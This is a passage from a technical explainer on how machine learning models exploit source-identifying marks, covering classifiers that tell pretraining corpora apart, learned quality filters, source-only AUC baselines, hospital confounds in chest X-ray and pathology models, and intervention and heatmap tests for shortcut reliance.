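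People do much worse than the classifier. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 unlabelled texts from each. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with a little under 88% for the classifier. Two people are too few to estimate human performance precisely, but the gap is large.

To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier on each version. For three versions, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reword every text while preserving its length and content.

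| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Text reworded sentence by sentence, with its format preserved | 83.2% |
| Text reworded with no instruction about format | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Text reworded without line breaks or lists unless they help readability | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

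Changing the wording alone lowered accuracy by about four points, while removing the formatting lowered it by 15. Formatting is an important clue, but the classifier still does well without it. The 66.0% also reflects a change in length. FineWeb's original texts were on average 196 tokens longer than C4's, and the third rewording reduced the gap to 118, which may have removed another clue. The word-count result comes from a simpler method that ignores word order, so it only roughly indicates how much the vocabularies differ.

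Subject matter probably explains little of the difference between C4 and FineWeb. When GPT-4o-mini sorted samples from all seven datasets into 13 themes, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar distributions. All three contained much more advertising than the four datasets with learned quality filters.

### Trained models reproduce the marks

In pretraining, the label is the next token, so a blank line after a document's first sentence can lead a model to predict more blank lines. That prediction is right for DCLM-Baseline and usually wrong for other datasets. Mansour and Heckel measured the effect of such differences by training one small model on each dataset and measuring its perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 54.8 on DCLM-Baseline, compared with 32.3 on DCLM-Baseline for the model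 trained on it.

A model trained on an equal mixture of the seven datasets, with the same total amount of text, came second on each. It had a perplexity of 32.8 on C4 and 33.4 on DCLM-Baseline, and it did best on two outside benchmarks. The comparison supports mixing sources over training on only one, but it does not separate the effects of formatting from those of content.

The marks also appear in text that trained models write. Mansour and Heckel used three public models, each pretrained on only one dataset: RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. They had each model generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched the generated text to the right dataset with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% on original text. The starting tokens helped the classifier slightly, because the researchers drew them from the first tokens of each model's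 own training texts.

Further training weakens the marks without removing them. In a test with only RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, accuracy was 99.0% on original text, 97.4% on text from the pretrained models, and 89.1% on text from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

This makes it possible to estimate the mixture of sources in a model's training data from its output. Suppose a share π_i of the model's text resembles source *i*, and the classifier assigns text from source *i* to source *j* with probability C_ij. On average, the share it assigns to source *j* is

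$$q_j=\sum_i \pi_i C_{ij}$$

If the classifier rarely makes mistakes, *q_j* is close to the true share π_j. Mansour and Heckel tested the idea on two models trained on known mixtures from SlimPajama, a dataset that combines sources such as books, code, Wikipedia and web pages. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The estimates were close for most sources. The classifier's main error was to assign some Common Crawl text to C4, which is a subset of Common Crawl. One of the models had not trained on scientific papers or on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost none of its text to either.

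The method works less well when datasets contain the same sources in different proportions. For example, if one dataset has more news than another, the classifier will tend to assign news from either dataset to the one with more news.

Mansour and Heckel also looked for traces of one model's output in another's fine-tuning data. They collected responses to prompts from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with model-written answers. Their small classifier could barely tell DeepSeek-V3's responses from GPT-4o's, with an error rate of 48.7%, although it separated other pairs of models relatively well. A stronger classifier still had an error rate of 30%. The two models were much easier to distinguish on prompts from two other datasets. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on such answers made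 it harder to distinguish from GPT-4o, reducing the stronger classifier's accuracy from 97.4% to 79.8%. This shows that such training could produce the effect, but it is only indirect evidence about what DeepSeek did.

### Quality filters that detect a source

A learned quality filter can be a dataset classifier. Developers train it to separate a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, then use its score as a measure of quality. Each training label records only which collection the text came from, so any mark that differs between the two collections helps the filter tell them apart, even if it is unrelated to quality.

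For DCLM-Baseline, Li, Fang and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were trusted examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and half were random web pages. They then kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes this filter's quality score as a measure of resemblance to the trusted examples.

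Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal filter of this kind would assign to a document *x* after training on equal numbers of trusted and web documents:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x)+p_W(x)}$$

Here *p_T* is the probability of the document in the trusted collection and *p_W* is its probability in the web text. The ranking depends only on their ratio, so a document scores highly when it is much more typical of the trusted collection than of the web. A document typical of both gets a middling score, however good it is.

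Filters pick up irrelevant differences. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one with OpenOrca, a set of instructions and model-written answers, as the trusted collection. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the filter scored shorter documents higher. This bias remained when the researchers changed the selection of OpenOrca documents, and disappeared only when they matched the lengths of the web documents to OpenOrca's. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar problem with a filter trained on the same kinds of data as DCLM-Baseline's. The filter gave many well-written, informative texts, including news articles, a near-zero probability of being high quality. A likely reason is that news is common on the web but rare in the trusted collection, which is mostly questions and answers.

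Yet these filters improve models. Li, Fang and colleagues compared filters based on different trusted collections by the resulting models' average score on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The filter based on OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one based on Wikipedia. A difference this large between two trusted collections suggests that the filters do not measure a single underlying quality.

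Nait Saada and colleagues found evidence against one explanation for the gains, that the filter selects text resembling the trusted collection and that such text is better to learn from. They trained models on increasingly selective subsets of web text. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but for most trusted collections, the models got better at predicting the trusted text at first and then got worse. With the strictest filters based on OpenOrca, models predicted OpenOrca worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

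The ratio in the formula explains this. A strict filter favours the part of the trusted collection that is least like the web over the rest. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted collection into ten groups by filter score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top group but greatly worsened it for the bottom group. The top group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. They conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that the remaining text need not resemble the trusted collection.

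They also report that filtered data can beat the trusted data itself, with 53.8% accuracy against 50.1%, but stricter selection may explain the difference. OpenOrca was too small to train on, so they replaced it with the top 20% of web text according to an OpenOrca filter. The higher-scoring model trained on the top 1% according to a second filter.

Some filters are trained on ratings instead of a trusted collection. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu was trained to predict a language model's ratings of pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. A page's style can still influence its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar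 filters rose by slightly more. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter.

The rewording may also have made some documents clearer, so some of the increase may be justified. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, and the human ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. That suggests some of the filter's faults come from the language model's ratings. But they had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

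Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from choosing certain kinds of page. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They matched the mix of topics and formats that each filter selected, but picked pages at random within each combination. This recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-Baseline's. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these tests therefore comes from favouring broad kinds of page. DCLM-Baseline's filter must use finer differences between pages, which could reflect real quality or subtler marks of its trusted sources.

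A filter trained on questions and answers might also favour pages that look like benchmark tests. *Gaperon* (2025) tested this by hiding 35 benchmark documents in web text and ranking them with four filters. Its results suggest that a focus on education may favour exam-style questions. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the overlaps they detected between DCLM-Baseline and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the accuracy of a model trained on the data rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Copied test questions therefore do not seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's results, although text in a similar format could still have helped.

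### Giving the model the source

Source information can also make pretraining more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not noticeably speed up training.

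An address could help because the model no longer has to infer the source, as it must in the mixture formula of Marty and colleagues. But the model then gets less practice at recognising the source from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this drawback in artificial languages, where models trained with source information became worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage.

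Models trained only on documents labeled with their web domain do worse when the domain is missing. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* therefore includes the domain for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model learns to work without it.

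## Measuring how well the source alone predicts the label

The source-only baseline is the score of a predictor that is given only the source of each example. It measures how much a model could gain from differences in the mix of labels between sources.

### Calculating the baseline

A source-only baseline scores each test example by the share of positive labels among training examples from the same source. It is evaluated with the same metric as the real model. For preference pairs, the equivalent baseline predicts the winner from which models wrote the two responses.

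In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. The two hospitals' records listed pneumonia at very different rates.

| Hospital | Images with pneumonia | Images without | Share with pneumonia |
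|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |

Calling every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative catches 14,515 of the 15,868 cases, or 91.5%. It also flags 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, or 20.1%. For a predictor with only two possible scores, the AUC follows directly from these two rates:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1+0.915-0.201}{2}=0.857$$

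Counting pairs gives the same answer. Suppose we draw one image with pneumonia and one without at random. In 73.1% of such pairs, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 1.7% the hospitals are reversed, and it ranks them incorrectly. In the other 25.2% both images come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test images.

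Accuracy would have hidden the problem. Most images at both hospitals show no pneumonia, so the most accurate guess from the hospital alone is "no pneumonia" every time. That guess is right for 89.7% of the images, the same as the best guess made without knowing the hospital.

The counts also determine how much a well-calibrated model would adjust for the hospital. The odds of pneumonia are 14,515 to 27,881 at Mount Sinai and 1,353 to 110,767 at NIH. Changing the hospital from NIH to Mount Sinai, with the evidence from the image held fixed, therefore multiplies the odds by about 43. In the Bayes formula for an ideal predictor, this adds 3.75 to the within-source log odds.

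Probably only part of that gap reflects how ill the patients were. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH's. Both causes let a model predict the label better by recognising the hospital.

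With more than two sources, the baseline is

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{s,t}p_s\,n_t\left[\mathbf 1(r_s>r_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(r_s=r_t)\right]$$

where *p_s* is the share of all positive test examples that come from source *s*, *n_t* is the share of all negative ones that come from source *t*, and *r* is a source's rate of positives in training. If every source has the same rate, the result is 0.5. If each label has its own sources, as in some early COVID-19 X-ray datasets, it is 1, and a perfect test score then says nothing about whether the model can recognise the disease.

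Gaps in prevalence are common in public collections too. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists edema, a build-up of fluid, in 26.0% of images in CheXpert, from California, and 1.2% in PadChest, from Spain. When the two are pooled, the source alone predicts edema with an AUC of about 0.69.

### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of those from a third system, Indiana University's. The corners of the image were especially informative, because technicians often place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the source without the token. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify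 NIH with at least 95% certainty.

That figure probably overstates how widely the marks are spread, because the network's output for a region also depends on the pixels around it. Compton and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving networks only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray. The networks still identified which of four collections an X-ray came from 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

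Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia-detection networks, one on each hospital's images and one on both hospitals' images combined. They held out Indiana's images as an external test. The table compares each network's AUC with that of the hospital-only predictor.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
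| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital only, no image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, well above its score at either hospital. The pair counts explain how. Take a ranking that puts every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and uses the network's own scores only to order images within each hospital. Its AUC would be

$$0.731+0.184\times0.805+0.068\times0.733=0.929$$

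where the weights are the shares of pairs with a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative, with both images from Mount Sinai, and with both from NIH. The network's actual score is almost identical. Its performance is what one would expect from a model that sorts by hospital first and looks for pneumonia second.

Sicker patients at Mount Sinai could produce a similar result without any shortcut, because their X-rays might look worse. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's images helps separate the two explanations, because it could not learn that pneumonia is rarer at NIH. It scored 0.862 on the pooled images. Adding NIH's images to the training data raised the pooled score by 0.069 but the scores within the two hospitals by only 0.003 and 0.016, so nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between hospitals.

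In Indiana the joint network scored 0.815, significantly below its 0.931 on the pooled test, so the pooled test greatly overestimated how well the network would do elsewhere. These results don't show that pooling the hospitals did harm, because the joint network was still the best of the three in Indiana. The gap between the two scores also has other possible explanations, since Indiana's patients were all outpatients, and people rather than software labelled its images.

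### Changing only the prevalence

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In each cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The source-only column below follows from the two hospitals' prevalences.

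| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Source-only AUC | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. As the prevalences moved apart, its score rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana.

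This is the strongest evidence in the study that the link between hospital and label causes the inflated scores. The researchers set the prevalence themselves and kept the hospitals and the amount of data the same, whereas a comparison between real hospitals changes the patients, scanners and labelling together. They also ran the experiment in both directions, and the internal score rose whichever hospital had more cases. If Mount Sinai's cases were just easier to detect, moving cases to NIH should have lowered that score.

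The evidence that performance in Indiana declined is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one with 9.9% at Mount Sinai. The significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score and support a widening gap between the two scores.

Later experiments on tissue images from cancer patients confirm the effect with newer models, known as foundation models. These learn from very large numbers of unlabelled images and produce a numerical description of each new image, which other researchers use to train small classifiers. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) examined 20 foundation models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the work, reports that the hospital an image came from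 can be predicted from its description with 88% to 98% accuracy.

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) varied how strongly hospital and cancer were linked in the training data. The researchers trained each classifier on 30,000 small image patches of lymph nodes, half of them cancerous, from two Dutch hospitals. In the test set, all the cancer came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. Accuracy was above 90% when each hospital had supplied equal numbers of cancerous and normal patches for training. It fell below 50% when the training data was also completely split by hospital, but with the hospitals swapped.

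That last condition is extreme, because nothing in the training data shows whether the classifier should learn to detect cancer or identify the hospital. A less extreme mixture is more informative. When 83% of one hospital's training patches and 17% of the other's contained cancer, accuracy still dropped significantly, even though about one patch in six contradicted the shortcut.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, used a fairer test set, in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. They kept the number of training slides fixed and strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data in five steps, for six foundation models and four sets of skin, breast and lung tissue. Performance generally fell as the link grew stronger, but by very different amounts. Two models trained on text as well as images still performed well on one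 of the breast cancer sets when the link was strong.

Carretero and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are independent and 1 when either one determines the other. For two hospitals and two labels,

$$V=\sqrt{\chi^2/M}$$

where *M* is the number of training slides and χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence. V can make a strong cue for a rare label look weak. In Zech and colleagues' most extreme cohorts, 99% of the cases come from one hospital, but V is only 0.22 because most of that hospital's patients still don't have pneumonia. The source-only AUC of 0.758 gives a better idea of what a model could gain.

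### Scoring within each source

A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which of that hospital's patients have pneumonia. Comparing them with patients in Maryland is no help, but such comparisons between hospitals make up three quarters of the pairs behind the pooled AUC. Separate scores for each source leave them out. They can also be averaged into one figure:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}=\sum_s p_s\,\text{AUC}_s$$

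Here *p_s* is again the share of positives that come from source *s*. The source-only predictor always scores 0.5 on this measure. Zech and colleagues' joint network scores about 0.80, compared with 0.931 on the pooled images. Medical studies outside machine learning sometimes make a similar adjustment. *Prospective validation of imaging and serum diagnostic biomarkers of steatohepatitis and fibrosis*, which evaluates tests for a liver disease, includes country-adjusted AUCs because disease rates and test values may differ between countries.

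A report should give both the average and the separate score for each source, because a large source can hide failure on a small one in the average. It should also give the number of positives for each score, because an AUC based on a few dozen cases is imprecise. A source with only one label has no AUC, and its examples can contribute only to comparisons between sources.

Pooling images from different hospitals distorts measures of a network's decisions as well as its rankings. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold at which the joint network caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. With one threshold for the pooled set, the network correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia, but with a separate threshold for each hospital, it cleared only 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at NIH. NIH supplied less than a tenth of the pneumonia cases, so the network can miss more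 than half of them at the pooled threshold and still catch 95% overall.

Compton and colleagues divided their test images into four groups by hospital and diagnosis and reported the accuracy of the worst group. Using the four public X-ray collections that Dack and Dai later studied, they compared networks trained on one collection with networks trained on two. They tested both on the same images from the two collections. Adding the second collection lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of collections and diagnoses (43%). When they held the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

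They then checked whether the errors matched a hospital shortcut. This shortcut would raise accuracy for diseased patients at the hospital where the disease is common and for healthy patients at the other hospital, and lower it for everyone else. Accuracy changed in these directions in 37 of the 47 cases. Part of the decline may still have another cause, because group accuracy depends on the cutoff between positive and negative. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, so the networks were missing most cases in some groups anyway. Reporting each group's AUC alongside its accuracy would help distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed cutoff.

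### Choosing what counts as a source

A model's score can depend on a shortcut even when all the images come from one hospital, because a hospital contains many sources. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital had stored the Fujifilm images with black and white inverted, and they carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

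Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. But the rates are fairly close and 93% of the images came from the wards, so the source-only AUC for this split is only about 0.51. Although a model can identify the department perfectly from the images, the department barely helps predict pneumonia across the hospital.

Several properties of the source can predict the label much better together than individually. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. They predicted fractures from records of how the hospital had handled the scan, such as the scanner, department, date and priority of the order. These records alone gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a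 model that used only the image. Adding the image to the records did not improve the prediction.

The image-only model could have been using the same information, since the scanner model could be predicted perfectly from the image, and the order's priority with an AUC of 0.79. To test this, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets that matched each fracture with a similar patient who had none. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76, and matching on all the patient information, including recent falls and pain, reduced it to 0.67. When they also matched on the hospital records, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. Balancing only age and sex would not have exposed the problem.

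This model was fairly weak, because it learned from only 572 images with fractures and its final step summarised each image in ten numbers. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on an Australian hip fracture model that had more training data and used close-up images of the hip joint. That model scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer records to match on. So hospital records can predict fractures well even though some fracture models don't depend on them.

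It helps to group examples by any property that could leave a trace in them and whose relationship with the label might differ where the model will be used. For X-rays, these properties are usually the hospital, department and device, plus the period if a hospital replaced its scanners or changed its labelling during the collection. It makes sense to calculate a baseline from each property separately and then, as Badgeley and colleagues did, from a simple model that uses them all.

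If the grouping is so fine that every patient counts as a source, the training labels give per-patient rates that don't help predict labels for new patients. The baseline therefore needs testing on held-out patients, and groups with few examples need merging. Some source properties also carry medical information. A high-priority order may reflect a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, which is a legitimate reason to expect one. But if the model's score depends on the priority, a doctor who already knows it could count it twice.

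The necessary records often don't exist. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that most public chest X-ray datasets don't document scanner settings or image processing. The dataset's name may then be the only way to group images by source. A low source-only baseline for that grouping does not rule out a strong cue from an unrecorded device or department.

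## Testing whether a trained model relies on the source

A model may ignore the source even when it is readable from the data and predictive. Badgeley and colleagues' Australian hip fracture model ignored it, scoring just as well when hospital records could no longer help. Researchers check whether a particular model relies on the source by testing it on sources that supplied no training data, by changing a mark that identifies the source and seeing whether the prediction changes, or by inspecting what the model responds to.

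DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used all three approaches on networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained such networks on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, and DeGrave and colleagues deliberately did the same. Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a repository of images from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH hospital in Maryland. Each label had its own source, so the source-only AUC was 1.

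In the second dataset, the 1,596 positive X-rays came from several hospitals and the 96,270 negative X-rays came from one, and the two sets covered different years. The dataset had looked safer than the first because both sets came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

### Testing on held-out sources

The networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new X-rays from the same two collections but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also scored high on images from their own sources and low on the other dataset, so drawing both labels from one region had not prevented the problem.

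A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. The Spanish cases might be harder for any model, because the hospitals labelled them by laboratory test even when the lungs looked normal, while images in journal figures probably show clearer signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models or trained the network to predict a single label. Shortcuts are the best remaining explanation, although differences between the patients could still account for some of the gap.

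Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two ways of collecting the data. One network was trained on COVIDx, a public dataset from the COVID-Net project, and the other on a dataset of similar size from Henry Ford Health, whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. The table gives each network's AUC.

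| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx network barely works elsewhere. A perfect score on a task this hard should itself raise suspicion.

A good score on outside data is weaker evidence that a model ignores the source than a bad score is that it relies on it, because some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the frame in positive images than in negative ones. The Spanish dataset had a similar difference in positioning, and its positives and negatives also came from separate collections. A network that had learned to detect high shoulders would therefore score better on both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex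 and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from outside hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the training and the test hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They did not measure how much the transferable cues contributed, so the exact share is unknown.

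An outside test is more convincing when each source supplies examples of both labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and is scored separately. The model then can't raise its score by recognizing the source, but it can still rely on cues that accompany illness at most hospitals, such as the use of portable scanners for the sickest patients.

### Changing the mark

An intervention test asks whether a particular mark affects the prediction. If *x* is the original image, *x′* the edited one and *p* the model's predicted probability of disease, the effect of the edit in log odds is

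$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(x')}{1-p(x')}-\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between one COVID-19-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. These markers show the patient's left or right side, and their style differs between the collections. After the swap, the model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divided the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplied them by about a million.

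Any edit might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

$$\text{p-value}=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number that had a larger effect than the marker, in the same direction. The p-values were 0.001 for the positive image and 0.005 for the negative one, which correspond to zero and four such swaps out of 1,000. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again with a p-value of 0.005.

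The random patches make this strong evidence that the network responds to markers and shoulder position in these images. The evidence doesn't show how much either cue contributes to the network's accuracy, because each figure comes from a single image. Measuring that would require making the same edit to many images and counting how many diagnoses change.

A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital from many regions of an X-ray, so erasing one mark may leave the prediction unchanged because the network can still identify the hospital from the rest of the image. The test also covers only the marks that someone thought to edit.

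To look for cues they had not thought of, DeGrave and colleagues used image translation. They trained a CycleGAN, which consists of one network *G* that makes negative X-rays look positive, another network *F* that does the reverse, and two more that try to tell the translated images from real ones. Training also penalises any difference between *F*(*G*(*x*)) and the original *x*, which discourages unnecessary changes. The translated images differed from the originals in several ways:

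- the lungs became more or less opaque, which is a real sign of the disease
- markers and annotations appeared or vanished
- the borders of the image became lighter or darker

The COVID-19 networks reliably gave translated images the opposite label, so the translation had changed most of what they relied on. But it changed the lungs and the marks together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. Translation is more useful for finding cues that can then be tested one at a time.

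Newer image generators can make more specific edits. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) use a text prompt to add a disease to a healthy patient's X-ray, then check whether a classifier's predictions for other diseases change. This tests whether the classifier uses one disease as a cue for another, but the same method could test whether it relies on marks of origin. Adding one disease changed the predictions for the others in every classifier tested. Even in Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised an X-ray's ranking for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

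The edits sometimes changed more than intended. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. However, they saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images whose prompt asked only for fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those with other prompts. A higher prediction for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct, while a higher prediction for hernia is better evidence of a shortcut because the edits rarely added medically unrelated conditions.

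The generator can also leave traces in the images. RoentMod uses RoentGen, whose images Zhang and colleagues found to differ from real X-rays in contrast. Given a random real image and a random synthetic one, a network trained only to recognise a change in contrast ranked them in a consistent order 95% of the time. Those synthetic images were entirely generated rather than edited, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the brightness distribution after their edits. Still, a classifier might react to traces of editing instead of the added disease. Running the same edit with a prompt that adds nothing would help rule this out, much as the random patches did for DeGrave and colleagues.

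### Reading heatmaps

Heatmaps can suggest which marks to edit. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows, image edges and the shoulders. These findings led to the marker and shoulder experiments.

Finding a mark this way depends on someone looking at the right images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that a person can't examine heatmaps for thousands of pictures with equal care, while methods that measure a model's overall sensitivity to a feature work only for features someone has already named. Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures, reduces the work by grouping heatmaps automatically, so a person need only look at a few from each group.

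A mark that always sits in the same corner should form a clear group, while one that moves around or covers the whole picture is easier to miss. Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet's millions of pictures and to photographs of skin lesions. To check a suspected mark, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activity to separate pictures with the mark from pictures without it. The classifier's weights give a direction inside the network that represents the mark, and they measured how sensitive the network's output was to changes along that direction.

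A heatmap that highlights a mark is still poor evidence that the model relies on the mark. Clark and colleagues tested this with their cat and dog networks, each trained on pictures with the watermark mostly on dogs, equally often on both animals, or on neither. They showed all the networks the same test pictures and made heatmaps with five common methods, including the one Lapuschkin and colleagues had used.

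All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, typically giving it about twice the average importance of the picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training or equally common on both animals explained at most 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

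Brightness seems to explain much of this. Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical coding of the pictures, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks performed about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

The study used one type of network and each method's default settings. It also discarded the sign of each pixel's importance, so it could not distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. Heatmaps may do better in other conditions. In the horse photographs, the tag stood out only in the heatmap of the classifier that used it, though the deep network worked from smaller pictures. Clark and colleagues' result means that researchers should run an intervention test before concluding that a model uses a highlighted watermark. The same caution applies to groups of heatmaps, which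 could share a visible watermark that the model ignores.

DeGrave and colleagues' heatmap method extends one of the five that Clark and colleagues tested. The DeGrave team's case that the networks used laterality markers therefore depends on the swaps.

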